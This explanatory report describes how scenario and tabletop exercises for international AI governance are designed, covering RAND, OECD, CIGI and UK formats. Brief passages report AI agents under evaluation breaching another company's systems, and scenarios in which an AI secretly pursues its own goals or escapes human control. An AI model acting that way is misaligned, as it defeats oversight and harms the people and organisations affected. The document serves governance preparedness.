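# Scenario-based foresight exercises for international AI governance: how they are designed and what they produce

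## What these exercises are and which institutions they test

A scenario-based foresight exercise is a session in which people work through an imagined future to learn what to decide now. Armed forces and companies have run such sessions for decades. Governments now run them on artificial intelligence, largely to find out whether existing or proposed institutions would cope. The futures that matter most in the international work are one in which a major power stays outside a shared framework and one in which an AI incident suddenly requires several governments to act together.

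RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026). Fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of a cabinet while criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that their own government had backed and funded, to mount cyberattacks at scale. The organisers then introduced an equally capable competing model with few safety constraints. It was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it, so the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped. Among other things, the officials wanted thresholds for escalation agreed in advance and international arrangements that could start working quickly. The exercise showed them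 what they would lack in such a crisis, but did not estimate how likely one is.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, used to test choices rather than to predict the future. While a forecaster estimates how likely an event is, a scenario writer supposes that it has happened and asks what would follow. A scenario that never comes true can still be useful if working through it exposed a gap that somebody then closed. But because a scenario doesn't establish how likely the event is, it can't settle how much to spend on closing the gap. A list of emergency telephone contacts is cheap enough to justify without a probability, but a costly new inspectorate probably isn't, so the case for one needs an estimate of likelihood as well as a scenario.

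In *The Use of Scenarios*, the strategist Herman Kahn (1967) gave the classic definition of a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". The computer scientists Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, needed a definition of plausibility strict enough to program, and took theirs from the planning literature. A plausible scenario is one that can happen, whether or not it is likely, and analysts treat every scenario in a set as equally plausible. They also require each scenario to be internally consistent, bear on the decision at hand and challenge what the organisation expects, and the set to contain futures that differ in structure.

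These tests rule out many AI governance scenarios. A scenario is inconsistent if a state leaves an agreement to share confidential test results but, without explanation, still receives them. Three scenarios that differ only in the size of the same cyberattack are really one scenario.

RAND's exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, though definitions vary) also aim for preparedness rather than prediction, according to Rich Girven. He reports that the team completed 52 runs based on nine crisis scenarios in a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours.

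### Where the method came from

Kahn worked at RAND in the 1950s, where he wrote out how a nuclear war might start, escalate and end. He attached no probabilities to these sequences, according to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014). After Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in the 1960s, the corporate planners Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell approached him. According to Millett, they then changed the meaning of "scenario" from a chain of events leading from the present to one of several alternative future states. AI exercises use both senses. A crisis exercise works through a chain of events, as Kahn did, while a set of written scenarios for 2030 usually describes end states.

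Shell turned to scenarios because it had stopped trusting its forecasts. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that since 1965 the company had used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Longer-range studies then suggested that oil would shift from a buyers' market to a sellers' market. The first oil-price scenarios reached senior executives by mid-1971, according to the Harvard Business Review (2013), and in 1973 Shell recommended scenario planning across the group and phased out the old system.

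In an early attempt, Wack's team at Shell wrote four scenarios: no surprises, a tripling of the tax that oil-producing governments took, slow growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. The scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but Shell's top managers could do nothing with them. Wack concluded that planners must first separate what is already determined from what is open. In his example, anyone who has seen monsoon rain fall on the upper Ganges knows that the towns downstream will have high water within days. The team then studied the interests of each oil-producing country. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within the decade, so Iran would have reason to stop expanding output and push for higher prices. Anyone writing a scenario about a state that refuses an AI agreement needs to reason the same way, from the state's interests to its conduct.

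Shell's reputation for having foreseen the 1973 oil shock deserves some suspicion. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from the company's scenario archive, argues that much of it is a myth that Wack and his successors built up in the 1980s, and that Shell also used scenarios to persuade. The company showed the first set to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the cartel of oil-producing states, and later sets projected futures in which oil had no natural limits. The archive doesn't rule out that the scenarios also sharpened managers' thinking. But anyone who commissions a scenario, including an AI company or a ministry, has a stake in which futures people take seriously.

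Most of today's AI crisis exercises are based on a format RAND built just after the Cold War. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) wanted to know how Washington's policy community thought about the spread of nuclear weapons. They decided against a literature review because only a small part of that community publishes, and against interviews because they would have taken too long. They had no way to draw a random sample for a questionnaire, the answers would have depended on the wording, and the percentages would have looked more precise than they were. They also rejected a two-sided game between the United States and a new nuclear power, because each game might have developed differently, leaving no results to compare.

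Millot and colleagues settled on putting a fixed story to many groups. The exercises ran in four series, set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia, and 239 people joined at least one. Groups of six to twelve acted as advisers to the president and wrote a decision memo at each step. They began on "the day of" a critical change in the nuclear balance, moved to "the day after" someone had used a nuclear weapon, and finished on "the day before", months or years earlier, when policy might still have prevented or softened the crisis. The researchers claimed no statistical weight for the results, but believed they had found the main schools of thought.

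RAND's AGI exercises adapt this format. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) justify it in *Infinite Potential* by arguing that governments will probably make much of their AGI policy in response to specific crises, and that they can prepare for crises whose details they cannot foresee.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy states, used the method at a forum on 19 April 2023, where it assigned speakers to three imagined futures (OECD, 2023). In one, automated systems ran hospital triage, welfare payments and traffic enforcement; in another, everybody had a capable AI assistant. The scenarios described changed societies rather than emergencies like RAND's. At the same event, the OECD named the co-chairs of a new Expert Group on AI Futures, set up to help governments make forward-looking policy. According to the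 OECD, the experts advise informally, and the official body on AI policy is a separate working party of government delegates.

### The main formats

The formats differ mostly in who decides what happens next. In a tabletop exercise, participants play roles in a facilitated discussion of an unfolding crisis, without moving any real resources. The organisers control the story, so they can repeat the exercise with other people and compare the results. RAND's AGI version takes two hours, seats ten to sixteen people and requires no preparation. Others are larger. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports a four-hour American exercise with more than 50 experts from government and industry.

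In a multi-turn game, players receive new information each round, or turn, and decide what to do, and their decisions drive the story. The best-documented example is *Intelligence Rising*, a game about possible AI futures. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games played over four years. Unlike a fixed script, a game can show rivals provoking one another, but the story may differ each time it is played.

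Workshops allow more time and are less dramatic. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, based its *AI National Security Scenarios* on a full-day workshop it held with the Privy Council Office in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 officials, researchers and people from industry attended.

Backcasting starts from a described future and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it or prevent it. Kahn's circle had the idea early. The Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* calls it the goal-oriented approach and allows even implausible goals, such as world government, because people can learn from comparing them with the present. The "day before" step in RAND's format is a short backcast.

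| Format | Question it can answer | Usual length | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario set on paper | In which of several futures does a policy still work? | Weeks to months of drafting, for three to five narratives | A small writing team, often with outside experts |
| Workshop | What would a given future mean for different agencies and professions, and where do they disagree? | Half a day to two days | About 15 to 40 |
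| Tabletop exercise | Who would decide what in a crisis, and what would they lack? | Two to four hours | 10 to 20 per session, occasionally 50 or more |
| Multi-turn game | How do rivals' choices change one another over time? | Half a day to a day | Several small teams, each playing a state or company |
| Backcasting | What would have to happen, and in what order, to reach or avoid a given future? | Half a day, or a series of meetings | About 10 to 30 |
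| Expert survey in rounds | How far do specialists agree, and do they move once they see one another's reasons? | Weeks to months | Dozens, sometimes hundreds |

There is no fixed standard, and the lengths and numbers are rough. The questions an exercise is meant to answer matter more. An organiser who wants to know whether China would retaliate against an export ban learns little from a tabletop exercise in which the answer is already scripted. A survey will not show that two ministries each expect the other to make the first call.

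### The institutions under test

A stress test checks whether an institution or policy still does its job under a stated adverse condition. AI governance has no single institution to test. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping bodies with none in charge of the others, and that is a fair description as of December 2026. The paper warns that this arrangement can leave gaps between bodies and let states choose whichever forum suits them. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), however, prefer a dispersed arrangement in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, because duplication protects the whole system if one part fails. An exercise can test this disagreement directly by removing one body from the scenario and observing whether the players find another way to do its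 work.

**The EU AI Act** has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Makers of models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These powers are four months old. They apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe, even if their home governments object, but they give the Commission no authority over other governments. The Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses.

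**The Council of Europe's framework convention** is a binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, but states outside Europe may also join the treaty. It binds only those that ratify it and takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. Parties must assess and limit the risks that AI poses to rights, and a conference of the parties monitors how they do so, but no inspector or court enforces the treaty. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, so a government can largely avoid its obligations by treating an AI incident as a security matter, which is the situation an exercise is most likely to simulate.

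**The United Nations** has two new bodies, neither of which can give orders. The General Assembly created one of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 to assess evidence. It has 40 experts. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that the panel's preliminary report covered seven domains, from the science of AI to human rights and security. The panel's first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), dealt with a real incident from that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief warned that a local failure could spread across national boundaries. It came out on 21 September, in time for world leaders' annual meeting in New York but after the first responses to the incident.

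It is unclear whether governments would accept the panel's judgment in a dispute. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

The UN's other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups, who gathered for two days in Geneva in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). They meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) says that this time the co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea,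 must also hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into a UN review in September 2027. The first co-chairs found that states still differed over the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance.

**The G7 and the OECD** work through voluntary standards. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD collects reports from companies that choose to follow them. The OECD's own AI Principles are a recommendation to governments. Neither body can compel a company to act or punish one that doesn't. Their practical strengths are shared definitions and, in the G7's case, a membership small enough to confer at short notice.

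**AI safety and security institutes** are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Ten members formed an international network of them in November 2024, without China. The network is not based on a treaty, and the institutes get access to unreleased models largely because developers let them. Their resources are very uneven: The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts British funding at £360 million, while the American centre was to receive about US$10 million for the year. China and India have similar institutes. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it released findings six days after the announcement. That is fast enough to matter in a crisis, but the institute needed Anthropic's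 consent to get access.

None of these bodies has a general duty to coordinate governments when an AI incident crosses borders. Players in a multi-government exercise therefore have to improvise a way to coordinate through them, and how long this takes is one of the more useful things an organiser can record. If a major power stays out, the UN panel can still publish and the AI Act still applies to that country's companies if they sell in Europe, but the convention places no obligation on a government that has not ratified it.

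### The Chatham House Rule

Most reports on these exercises name no speakers, usually because the meetings were held under the Chatham House Rule. Participants may use what they hear, but they may not reveal who said it, the speaker's organisation, or who else attended. CIGI and the Privy Council Office used the Rule in Ottawa, where security and intelligence officials were present. The OECD's expert group meets under it by default and publishes summaries without attribution.

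Officials have good reason to want this protection, because the sessions are worth holding only if participants can admit that their agency has no plan or argue for a course that their minister has rejected. In role-play, if a newspaper quoted an official who was playing a president, readers could also mistake the words for government policy. Some organisers keep the scenario secret too. The American agency behind the 2024 exercise did not disclose what incident it had simulated, which Axios calls standard practice.

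The Rule encourages candour but makes reports harder to interpret. If organisers report only that "many participants" favoured a measure, readers can't tell whether the support came from officials who could carry it out or from visiting academics. Organisers can partly fix this without breaking the Rule by publishing how many people came from each kind of institution. In 1993, Millot and colleagues went further by printing participants' names and counting them by employer, though they attributed no opinions. Their count shows that 39 of the 239 participants came from RAND itself.

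## Setting the question and building the scenarios

### From a topic to a question

An exercise is most useful when it starts from a decision that somebody has to make. Suppose ten governments are considering an alert system, under which each would tell the others within a day if an AI system on its territory caused serious harm. A minister must decide whether to pay her country's share. A good question for the exercise would be "Would this alert system work if its largest member left?", because it specifies an institution and an event that would test it. A broad topic like "the future of AI governance" wouldn't help her much. Neither would "Can AI governance survive great-power rivalry?", because the players could finish the exercise without knowing whether the answer was yes.

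The words "work" and "left" in that question still need definitions. "Work" could mean that the nine remaining governments hear within a day about an incident in the departed state and learn enough to protect their own networks. "Left" could mean only that the government stops sending alerts, or also that it forbids its companies to talk to foreign officials. If the companies can still talk, the main issue will be whether anyone has arranged for them to do so. If they can't, the nine need some way of detecting incidents for themselves. Organisers should write down both definitions before the session, because afterwards it is tempting to call whatever the players managed a success.

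The way an outcome is defined affects which cases a scenario exercise can distinguish. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that released a set of AI scenarios in July 2025, defined a multilateral safety agreement as a binding framework, set up by at least 20 countries or regions including the United States, the EU and China, that restricts the development of the most powerful models. This definition is strict enough for two readers to apply it in the same way. But a treaty with sixty members that China refused to join would count the same as no treaty, so anyone interested in holdout states (those that decline to join an agreement, or leave it) would need an extra value for "all but one".

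The scenario also has to leave out the measure being tested, such as a working alert system, or there is nothing left to test. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) leaves out any intervention by the British government, so that a department can add its own policy and see what changes. An international exercise can't leave out every government's actions, because how other governments behave is most of the problem, so the scenario writers still have to decide what those governments do. The Government Office for Science also kept its scenarios broad enough for every department, and it encourages each policy team to write a narrower version by asking what such a world would mean for its own area.

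### How far ahead, and with whom

Most recent scenario sets describe 2030. The date should leave enough time for the decision to take effect. If a treaty needs four years of negotiation and ratification, a scenario set two years ahead can test only governments' existing arrangements. A distant date leaves more freedom to change the institutions themselves, but officials find it harder to say what they would do in 2045 than next spring. The Government Office for Science compromises by describing 2030 in full and adding a few points on 2040 to each scenario, and it warns that uncertainty grows considerably between the two dates.

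AI scenarios also go out of date unusually fast. British officials wrote their first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. That first set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), put the low end of AI capability in 2030 at a system limited to "call and response" under human oversight. By 2026 the office was describing agents that plan and carry out long tasks with minimal human intervention, so the low end was obsolete four years before 2030. The Centre for Future Generations finalised its scenarios in April 2025. In the slowest one, progress levels off by late 2026, which has not happened.

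The scenarios from CIGI's Ottawa workshop are also becoming dated. One of them, set in 2030, has AI agents completing programming tasks that would take an expert several hours or days. According to the Government Office for Science, METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI can finish alone, had already put the figure at 12 hours by February 2026, at a success rate of about half. CIGI lets readers substitute 2027 or 2035 for 2030, on the view that this changes only the odds of reaching each level of capability. Changing the date works for the technology but less well for institutions, because a treaty that could exist by 2035 may not be achievable by 2027.

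Organisers should also choose participants to suit the question. For the alert system, that would mean the duty officers who would send and receive the messages, lawyers who know what their governments may share, someone from a leading AI company, and someone who can argue the departing state's case well enough to make the others uncomfortable. CIGI sent its mixed group in Ottawa a background paper with the scenarios beforehand, borrowed facilitators for two of the breakout groups from Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight unit, and let participants comment on the draft report.

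The OECD's Global Strategy Group met for a day and a half on 15 and 16 October 2024, with Canada and Greece as co-chairs. According to the OECD, non-member states and business and trade union representatives joined the first part, on the futures of global AI governance. Members then met alone to work out what those futures meant for the OECD. This arrangement seems sensible because outsiders can explain how a future looks from their position, and members can speak frankly about their own organisation once the guests have left.

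The Centre for Future Generations consulted 20 experts and excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation to limit commercial influence. This also excluded the people who know best how an AI company would behave under pressure. The field is small, so exercises can share contributors. Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, who wrote up the Ottawa workshop, were both on the Centre's list of experts, and Cass-Beggs had earlier been head of strategic foresight at the OECD. Agreement between two of these scenario sets about what matters is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people may have shaped both.

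### The two-by-two matrix

The simplest way to build a set of scenarios is to choose two uncertain factors, make them the axes of a two-by-two grid, and write a story for each quadrant. People can remember four scenarios for a whole day, but every other factor either drops out or stays the same in all four.

The OECD used a matrix of four scenarios for its Global Strategy Group. It drew on scenarios from its expert group on AI futures, which had spent a year sorting through more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy priorities. One axis was safety and responsibility, and the other was inclusion and access. In what the OECD calls the "ideal" scenario, global governance achieves both aims and trustworthy AI benefits everybody. In the "worst-case" scenario it achieves neither, and in the two "suboptimal" scenarios it achieves one aim at the expense of the other.

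Nobody at such a meeting will defend the worst case or oppose the ideal, so discussion of those two corners tends to turn to how to get from one to the other, and participants can agree without choosing anything. The real disagreements are about the suboptimal corners, which raise the questions of whether a developing country would accept less thoroughly tested models if it otherwise got none, and whether a rich country would share a powerful model if that made misuse more likely. These questions suited the meeting because it concentrated on emerging and developing economies.

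A stress test needs conditions that governance has to cope with, but both of the OECD's axes measure how well governance has done. If a scenario states at the outset that the world's institutions failed to make AI safe, the players can't discover whether those institutions would have failed. However, the OECD says that the matrix guided its scenarios without limiting them, and the meeting was meant to help set the organisation's strategic direction. Asking governments which sacrifice they would rather make is a reasonable way to do that.

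For the alert system, a writer could have the largest member leave in all four scenarios and vary two things the remaining members don't control: how quickly the harm spreads and how many companies build leading models.

| | Harm spreads within hours | Harm builds up over months |
|---|---|---|
| **Two or three leading developers** | The nine governments know whom to call, but one company's silence leaves them blind | They have time to press the company, and the company has time to lobby them |
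| **Dozens of leading developers** | Somebody will probably notice, but nobody knows which report to believe | Evidence arrives piecemeal, and governments dispute whether there is an incident at all |

None of these corners is ideal, and each calls for different preparation, such as a direct line to a particular company or an agreed standard of evidence.

### Three variables in Ottawa

Using three variables lets scenario writers describe more of the world, but they have to decide which combinations to leave out. CIGI's first variable was the pace of AI progress to 2030, with five possible values: a stall, a plateau, continued fast development, acceleration to AGI, and exponential growth to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all mental tasks. The second was whether people can reliably control the most advanced systems. The third was how many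 developers work at the frontier: ten or more, one each in countries such as the United States and China, or a single one with an unassailable lead. Together these variables give 30 combinations, of which the workshop considered five.

- **AI Stall.** Systems in 2030 are only slightly better than those of 2026 but much more reliable. Anyone with a phone can afford them, including criminals and terrorists.
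- **Precarious Precipice.** AI outperforms people at many tasks but falls short of AGI, and experts disagree about whether a breakthrough is close. Countries that adopt AI quickly leap ahead of the rest.
- **Hypercompetition.** Two or more actors each control a superintelligence. Miscalculation between them could lead to a catastrophic war.
- **Hyperpower.** One actor controls the only superintelligence, and the danger is global tyranny.
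- **Rogue Superintelligence.** Nobody controls it.

CIGI published its reasons for this choice, so readers can challenge them. It favoured extreme futures because they are harder and governments usually neglect them. It merged the plateau with fast development because people living through a plateau couldn't be sure it would last. It skipped AGI as a separate stage, reasoning that anyone who had one such system could run many copies at high speed and would soon have superintelligence. It considered human control of a superintelligence highly unlikely, but included two scenarios that assume it because some companies and policymakers are counting on such control.

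Skipping AGI is the most questionable of these decisions for anyone interested in international agreements. If governments ever negotiate seriously about superintelligence, they would have both the motive and the chance in the months or years just before it arrives. The emphasis on extremes is easier to defend. CIGI argues that even a five percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would oblige governments to have plans. That argument supports including the extreme scenarios, but it doesn't show that superintelligence should take three of the five places, and officials who spend most of a day on it may leave with a distorted sense of how likely it is.

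None of the scenarios in the set specifies who belongs to an international agreement. CIGI lists the geopolitical context among several variables that readers may want to add, along with the rate of adoption, the price of computing power and officials' ability to follow the technology. Adding them all would quickly produce thousands of combinations.

### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis is a way to handle that many combinations. The analyst lists the variables and the values each can take, then checks every pair of values and rules out the pairs that cannot occur together. This eliminates every scenario that contains an excluded pair.

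As an example, an analyst could add membership of an international agreement to the three Ottawa variables. Membership can take three values: all the major powers have joined, one has stayed out, or there is no agreement. The pace of progress has five values, controllability two and the number of developers three, which gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 90 combinations. To count the pairs of values, the analyst multiplies the numbers of values for every two variables and adds the results: 10 + 15 + 15 + 6 + 6 + 9 = 61.

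Four strikes might go as follows.

| Pair struck out | Reason | Combinations removed | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall, with a single leading developer | Rivals would catch up while the leader stood still | 6 | 84 |
| Plateau, with a single leading developer | A slow leader also loses an unassailable lead | 6 | 78 |
| Superintelligence, with ten or more leading developers | Whoever automates AI research first pulls away from the rest | 6 | 72 |
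| Stall, with uncontrollable systems | Engineers would have years to make the same systems reliable | 6 | 66 |

Striking out 4 of the 61 pairs removed 24 of the 90 combinations, because each pair appears in several. "Stall, with uncontrollable systems" appears in nine, but striking out the first pair had already removed three of those.

Each of these reasons can be challenged. An analyst could keep the pairing of a single leader with a stall by assuming that the leader owns most of the world's advanced chips. Whether other pairs are consistent depends on definitions. A superintelligence could exist in 2030 with all the major powers in the agreement if the agreement is only an alert system, since that restricts nobody. If the agreement bans superintelligence, an analyst might strike out the pair, leaving 62 combinations. This assumes that the ban works, so an analyst who wanted to test the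 ban would have to keep the pair.

Checking 61 pairs instead of 90 combinations saves little effort, but the saving grows with the number of variables. The Centre for Future Generations used nine yes-or-no conditions, which produce 512 combinations but only 144 pairs. It had started with 25 candidates and dropped those that were mainly causes of other changes, such as a public backlash, or mainly effects, such as job losses. The remaining nine included automated AI research, a method for aligning systems too capable for people to check, powerful open-weight models, a US–China race and the multilateral agreement described above. Each condition had a threshold. For example, US–China competition counted as a race only if both governments had launched large projects, such as investments of more than $10 billion, in pursuit of a decisive strategic advantage.

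Checking conditions in pairs does not catch every inconsistency, so the centre also ruled out a combination of three: one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and there is no multilateral agreement. Any two of these can hold together, but the centre reasoned that all three can't, because the front-runner would probably be an American company, which would then have to be both at least a year ahead and less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival.

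The centre gives four examples of combinations it discarded, which alone would reduce the 512 to 210. Its reasons for discarding them differ in kind. The front-runner case is close to a logical contradiction. Another exclusion, a US–China race without automated AI research, rests on the political judgement that governments would not treat AI as a national security priority unless it was improving itself. This is doubtful, since governments can spend $10 billion on an expectation. The centre admits that a third combination, powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, is plausible, but left it out because misuse matters more to policymakers and it wanted a manageable set. (The pair of codes printed beside this explanation is presumably a mistake, since it stands for the opposite case, in which safeguards fail.) Readers can spot such problems only because the centre published its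 exclusions, which few organisers do.

After the exclusions, the team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories without using any calculation, wrote them year by year and sent them to the experts. In the first draft, the team assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict. Some experts argued for a long standoff instead, so the centre wrote both endings. It considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it.

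The published set, Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. In *Plateau*, progress slows, and cheap, widely available AI leads either to a calm "bright winter" or to mass cyberattacks. In *Big AI*, a few companies dominate, and the endings differ in whether governments can still stand up to them. *Diplomacy* follows states that bargain over controls after a serious incident. *Arms Race* ends in war or a standoff, and *Take-off* ends in a loss of human control or a world of many competing developers. The centre introduces the scenarios through two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several lead it. This is very nearly a two-by-two matrix again, although the process began with 512 combinations. Starting from the larger set still lets the centre say what it left out.

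### What to vary and what to hold still

The first British set of scenarios also went through a morphological analysis. Officials sorted 27 uncertainties into five groups: capability, access to AI, safety, the extent of use, and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each group gave 32 combinations. Consistency checks reduced these to 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. More than 70 experts contributed to the process. The final scenarios had titles such as "AI 'Wild West'", "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "AI Disappoints".

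The Government Office for Science excluded any future that was "largely benign or favourable" from its five scenarios, because most of the experts had told it that good outcomes would require policy and it had already ruled new policy out of the scenarios. This makes the set a demanding stress test, since departments can't assume that things will go well. It also means that the set can't show a proposed measure to be unnecessary, because in every scenario something has gone wrong because government didn't act. At an OECD meeting in November 2024, members of its expert group on AI futures asked that new scenarios cover the full range of developments rather than focus only on risks or only on benefits.

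The British office partly changed its approach in its June 2026 edition, which scores six uncertainties from one to five, now separates job losses from adoption, and has five new scenarios. In *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*, progress slows, with little disruption in one and a great deal in the other. *Transformation Economy* combines fast progress with mass displacement of workers, and in *Take-Off* the leading AI system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. The office added *Augmented Growth* to give a more balanced picture. In that scenario, the economy booms, people keep a role in most work, and allied countries agree on safety standards.

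That last scenario may be the most useful of the five for testing international institutions, because even there governments struggle to confirm who is keeping to the standards. An official who assumes that agreement is the hard part would have to think about verification. In *Take-Off*, the United States gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance limited access to its best systems, months after it gets them. A country outside the alliance could use this scenario to consider what it would know and when.

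The OECD took a narrower approach in February 2026. Its *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* varies only how far AI advances, in four scenarios that run from stalled to accelerated progress. The idea had come up at the expert group's meeting in November 2024, where participants wanted to define capability scenarios carefully first, then use them to study health care, education and other fields. The OECD says nine national delegations contributed to the paper, including those of Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom.

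Varying only one factor across scenarios, as in a laboratory experiment, lets organisers identify what caused a difference in outcome. If the alert system copes with stalled AI progress but fails under accelerated progress, the pace of progress explains the difference. But these scenarios don't test what happens when a member leaves. To test that, an organiser has to add membership as a second variable, and four capability scenarios with three kinds of membership make twelve combinations.

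*Four visions on the future of global governance, AI, and climate change*, an article in the journal AI & Society, does nearly the opposite. According to the abstract in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, its four scenarios for 2045 explore how systems of governance influence AI development and responses to climate change, and how both influence governance in return. The article's stated aim is to expand the imagination, and two decades is long enough for today's institutions to have merged, closed or changed beyond recognition. This suits a foreign ministry deciding which kind of international order to work towards. It is of little use to the minister with the alert system, because that system may not exist in any of the four scenarios.

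| Scenario set | What varies | How the writers reached the final set |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Global Strategy Group, 2024 | Safety and responsibility; inclusion and access | All four corners of a matrix |
| CIGI, 2025 | Pace of progress, controllability, number of leading developers | 5 of 30 combinations, for stated reasons |
| Government Office for Science, first edition | Five uncertainties with two extremes each | 32 combinations, cut to 13, then to 5 by vote |
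| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | Nine yes-or-no conditions | 512 combinations, grouped into 10 stories |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 edition | Six uncertainties on five-point scales | 5 scenarios on three technological trajectories, by research and expert judgement |
| OECD, 2026 | AI progress only | 4 scenarios, from stalled to accelerated |
| *Four visions* | Global governance, with AI and climate policy | 4 scenarios for 2045 |

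### Language models as scenario writers

Most foresight specialists who use AI use it before the writing starts. The World Economic Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 specialists in 55 countries, as reported in the Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). Between 60% and 69% use AI for early research such as summarising material and scanning for and grouping new developments, according to the Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025). They find it good at gathering and summarising but don't trust its judgement. The respondents came from professional foresight networks, so they may be keener on new methods than the average ministry, or more protective of their craft.

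A language model can also do the consistency check. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of what human civilisation might look like from space in a thousand years, began with three factors and 16 combinations of their values. It used Anthropic's model Claude to help assess which pairs of values were consistent, kept the pairs that scored moderate or high, and ended with three viable scenarios, which Claude then described in prose. This lets a small team quickly do what would otherwise take a workshop. But the check discarded 13 of the 16 combinations. In a governance exercise, somebody should read the reason for each rejection, because a model trained on existing writing may well label a future inconsistent when it is only unfamiliar.

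Long stories have the opposite problem. Abdelwahed and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models' narratives read smoothly but often failed to stay consistent. Models have improved quickly, so that research may understate what current ones can do. Still, smooth prose makes a contradiction easier to miss, and a player who finds one halfway through an exercise may stop taking the rest seriously.

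Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program that generates scenarios without a language model. An analyst writes down which events are possible, what each one requires and which facts can't coexist (for example, an oil embargo can't continue after the cartel behind it has split). The program then finds every outcome that a limited number of events can produce. Starting from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, it put 5 of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war. These included all three wars that broke out among those countries over the next five years. That result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers developed the program after those wars had begun. The method does guarantee that no scenario breaks the analyst's rules, but the analyst still has to write good ones. An organiser could have a language model write up the outcomes afterwards.

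For now, language models are probably most useful for illustrating and varying scenarios. A team that has settled on four scenarios can have a model rewrite each one as an embassy cable, a company's incident notice or a newspaper front page, and then correct the drafts. The Government Office for Science tried something like this in its first edition, with AI-generated text and pictures. It left in the errors, such as a picture of a group of experts signing a table, to show the tools' limits.

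### How a bad set gives itself away

An organiser can easily test whether a set of scenarios will work by asking a few colleagues who had no part in the writing to read the drafts a week or two before the session. Each reader independently picks the future they would most like to live in and notes what their government should do in each scenario.

If they all pick the same future, the session is likely to turn into a discussion of how desirable that future is. The OECD's matrix would fail this test because one of its corners is good on both axes. A writer can repair such a set by giving the favourite a serious drawback. In the ideal corner, for instance, AI might be safe and available to everyone because two governments inspect every large data centre in the world. Some participants would find that acceptable in exchange for the benefits, others would be appalled, and the organisers would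 learn from the argument.

If the colleagues write the same action under every scenario, either the scenarios are too alike or the action is too vague. In CIGI's own summary, the suggested response to each of the three superintelligence scenarios begins with "international cooperation". But that cooperation would take three very different treaties, one to reduce the risk of war in Hypercompetition, one to make superintelligence serve humanity in Hyperpower, and one to prevent anyone from building an uncontrollable superintelligence in the last scenario. Two evenly matched powers might sign an arms-control agreement because each fears the other, while a single power with an unassailable lead has little reason to sign anything. Colleagues who write "cooperate" have not yet noticed these differences, so the facilitator should ask them who would sign and why.

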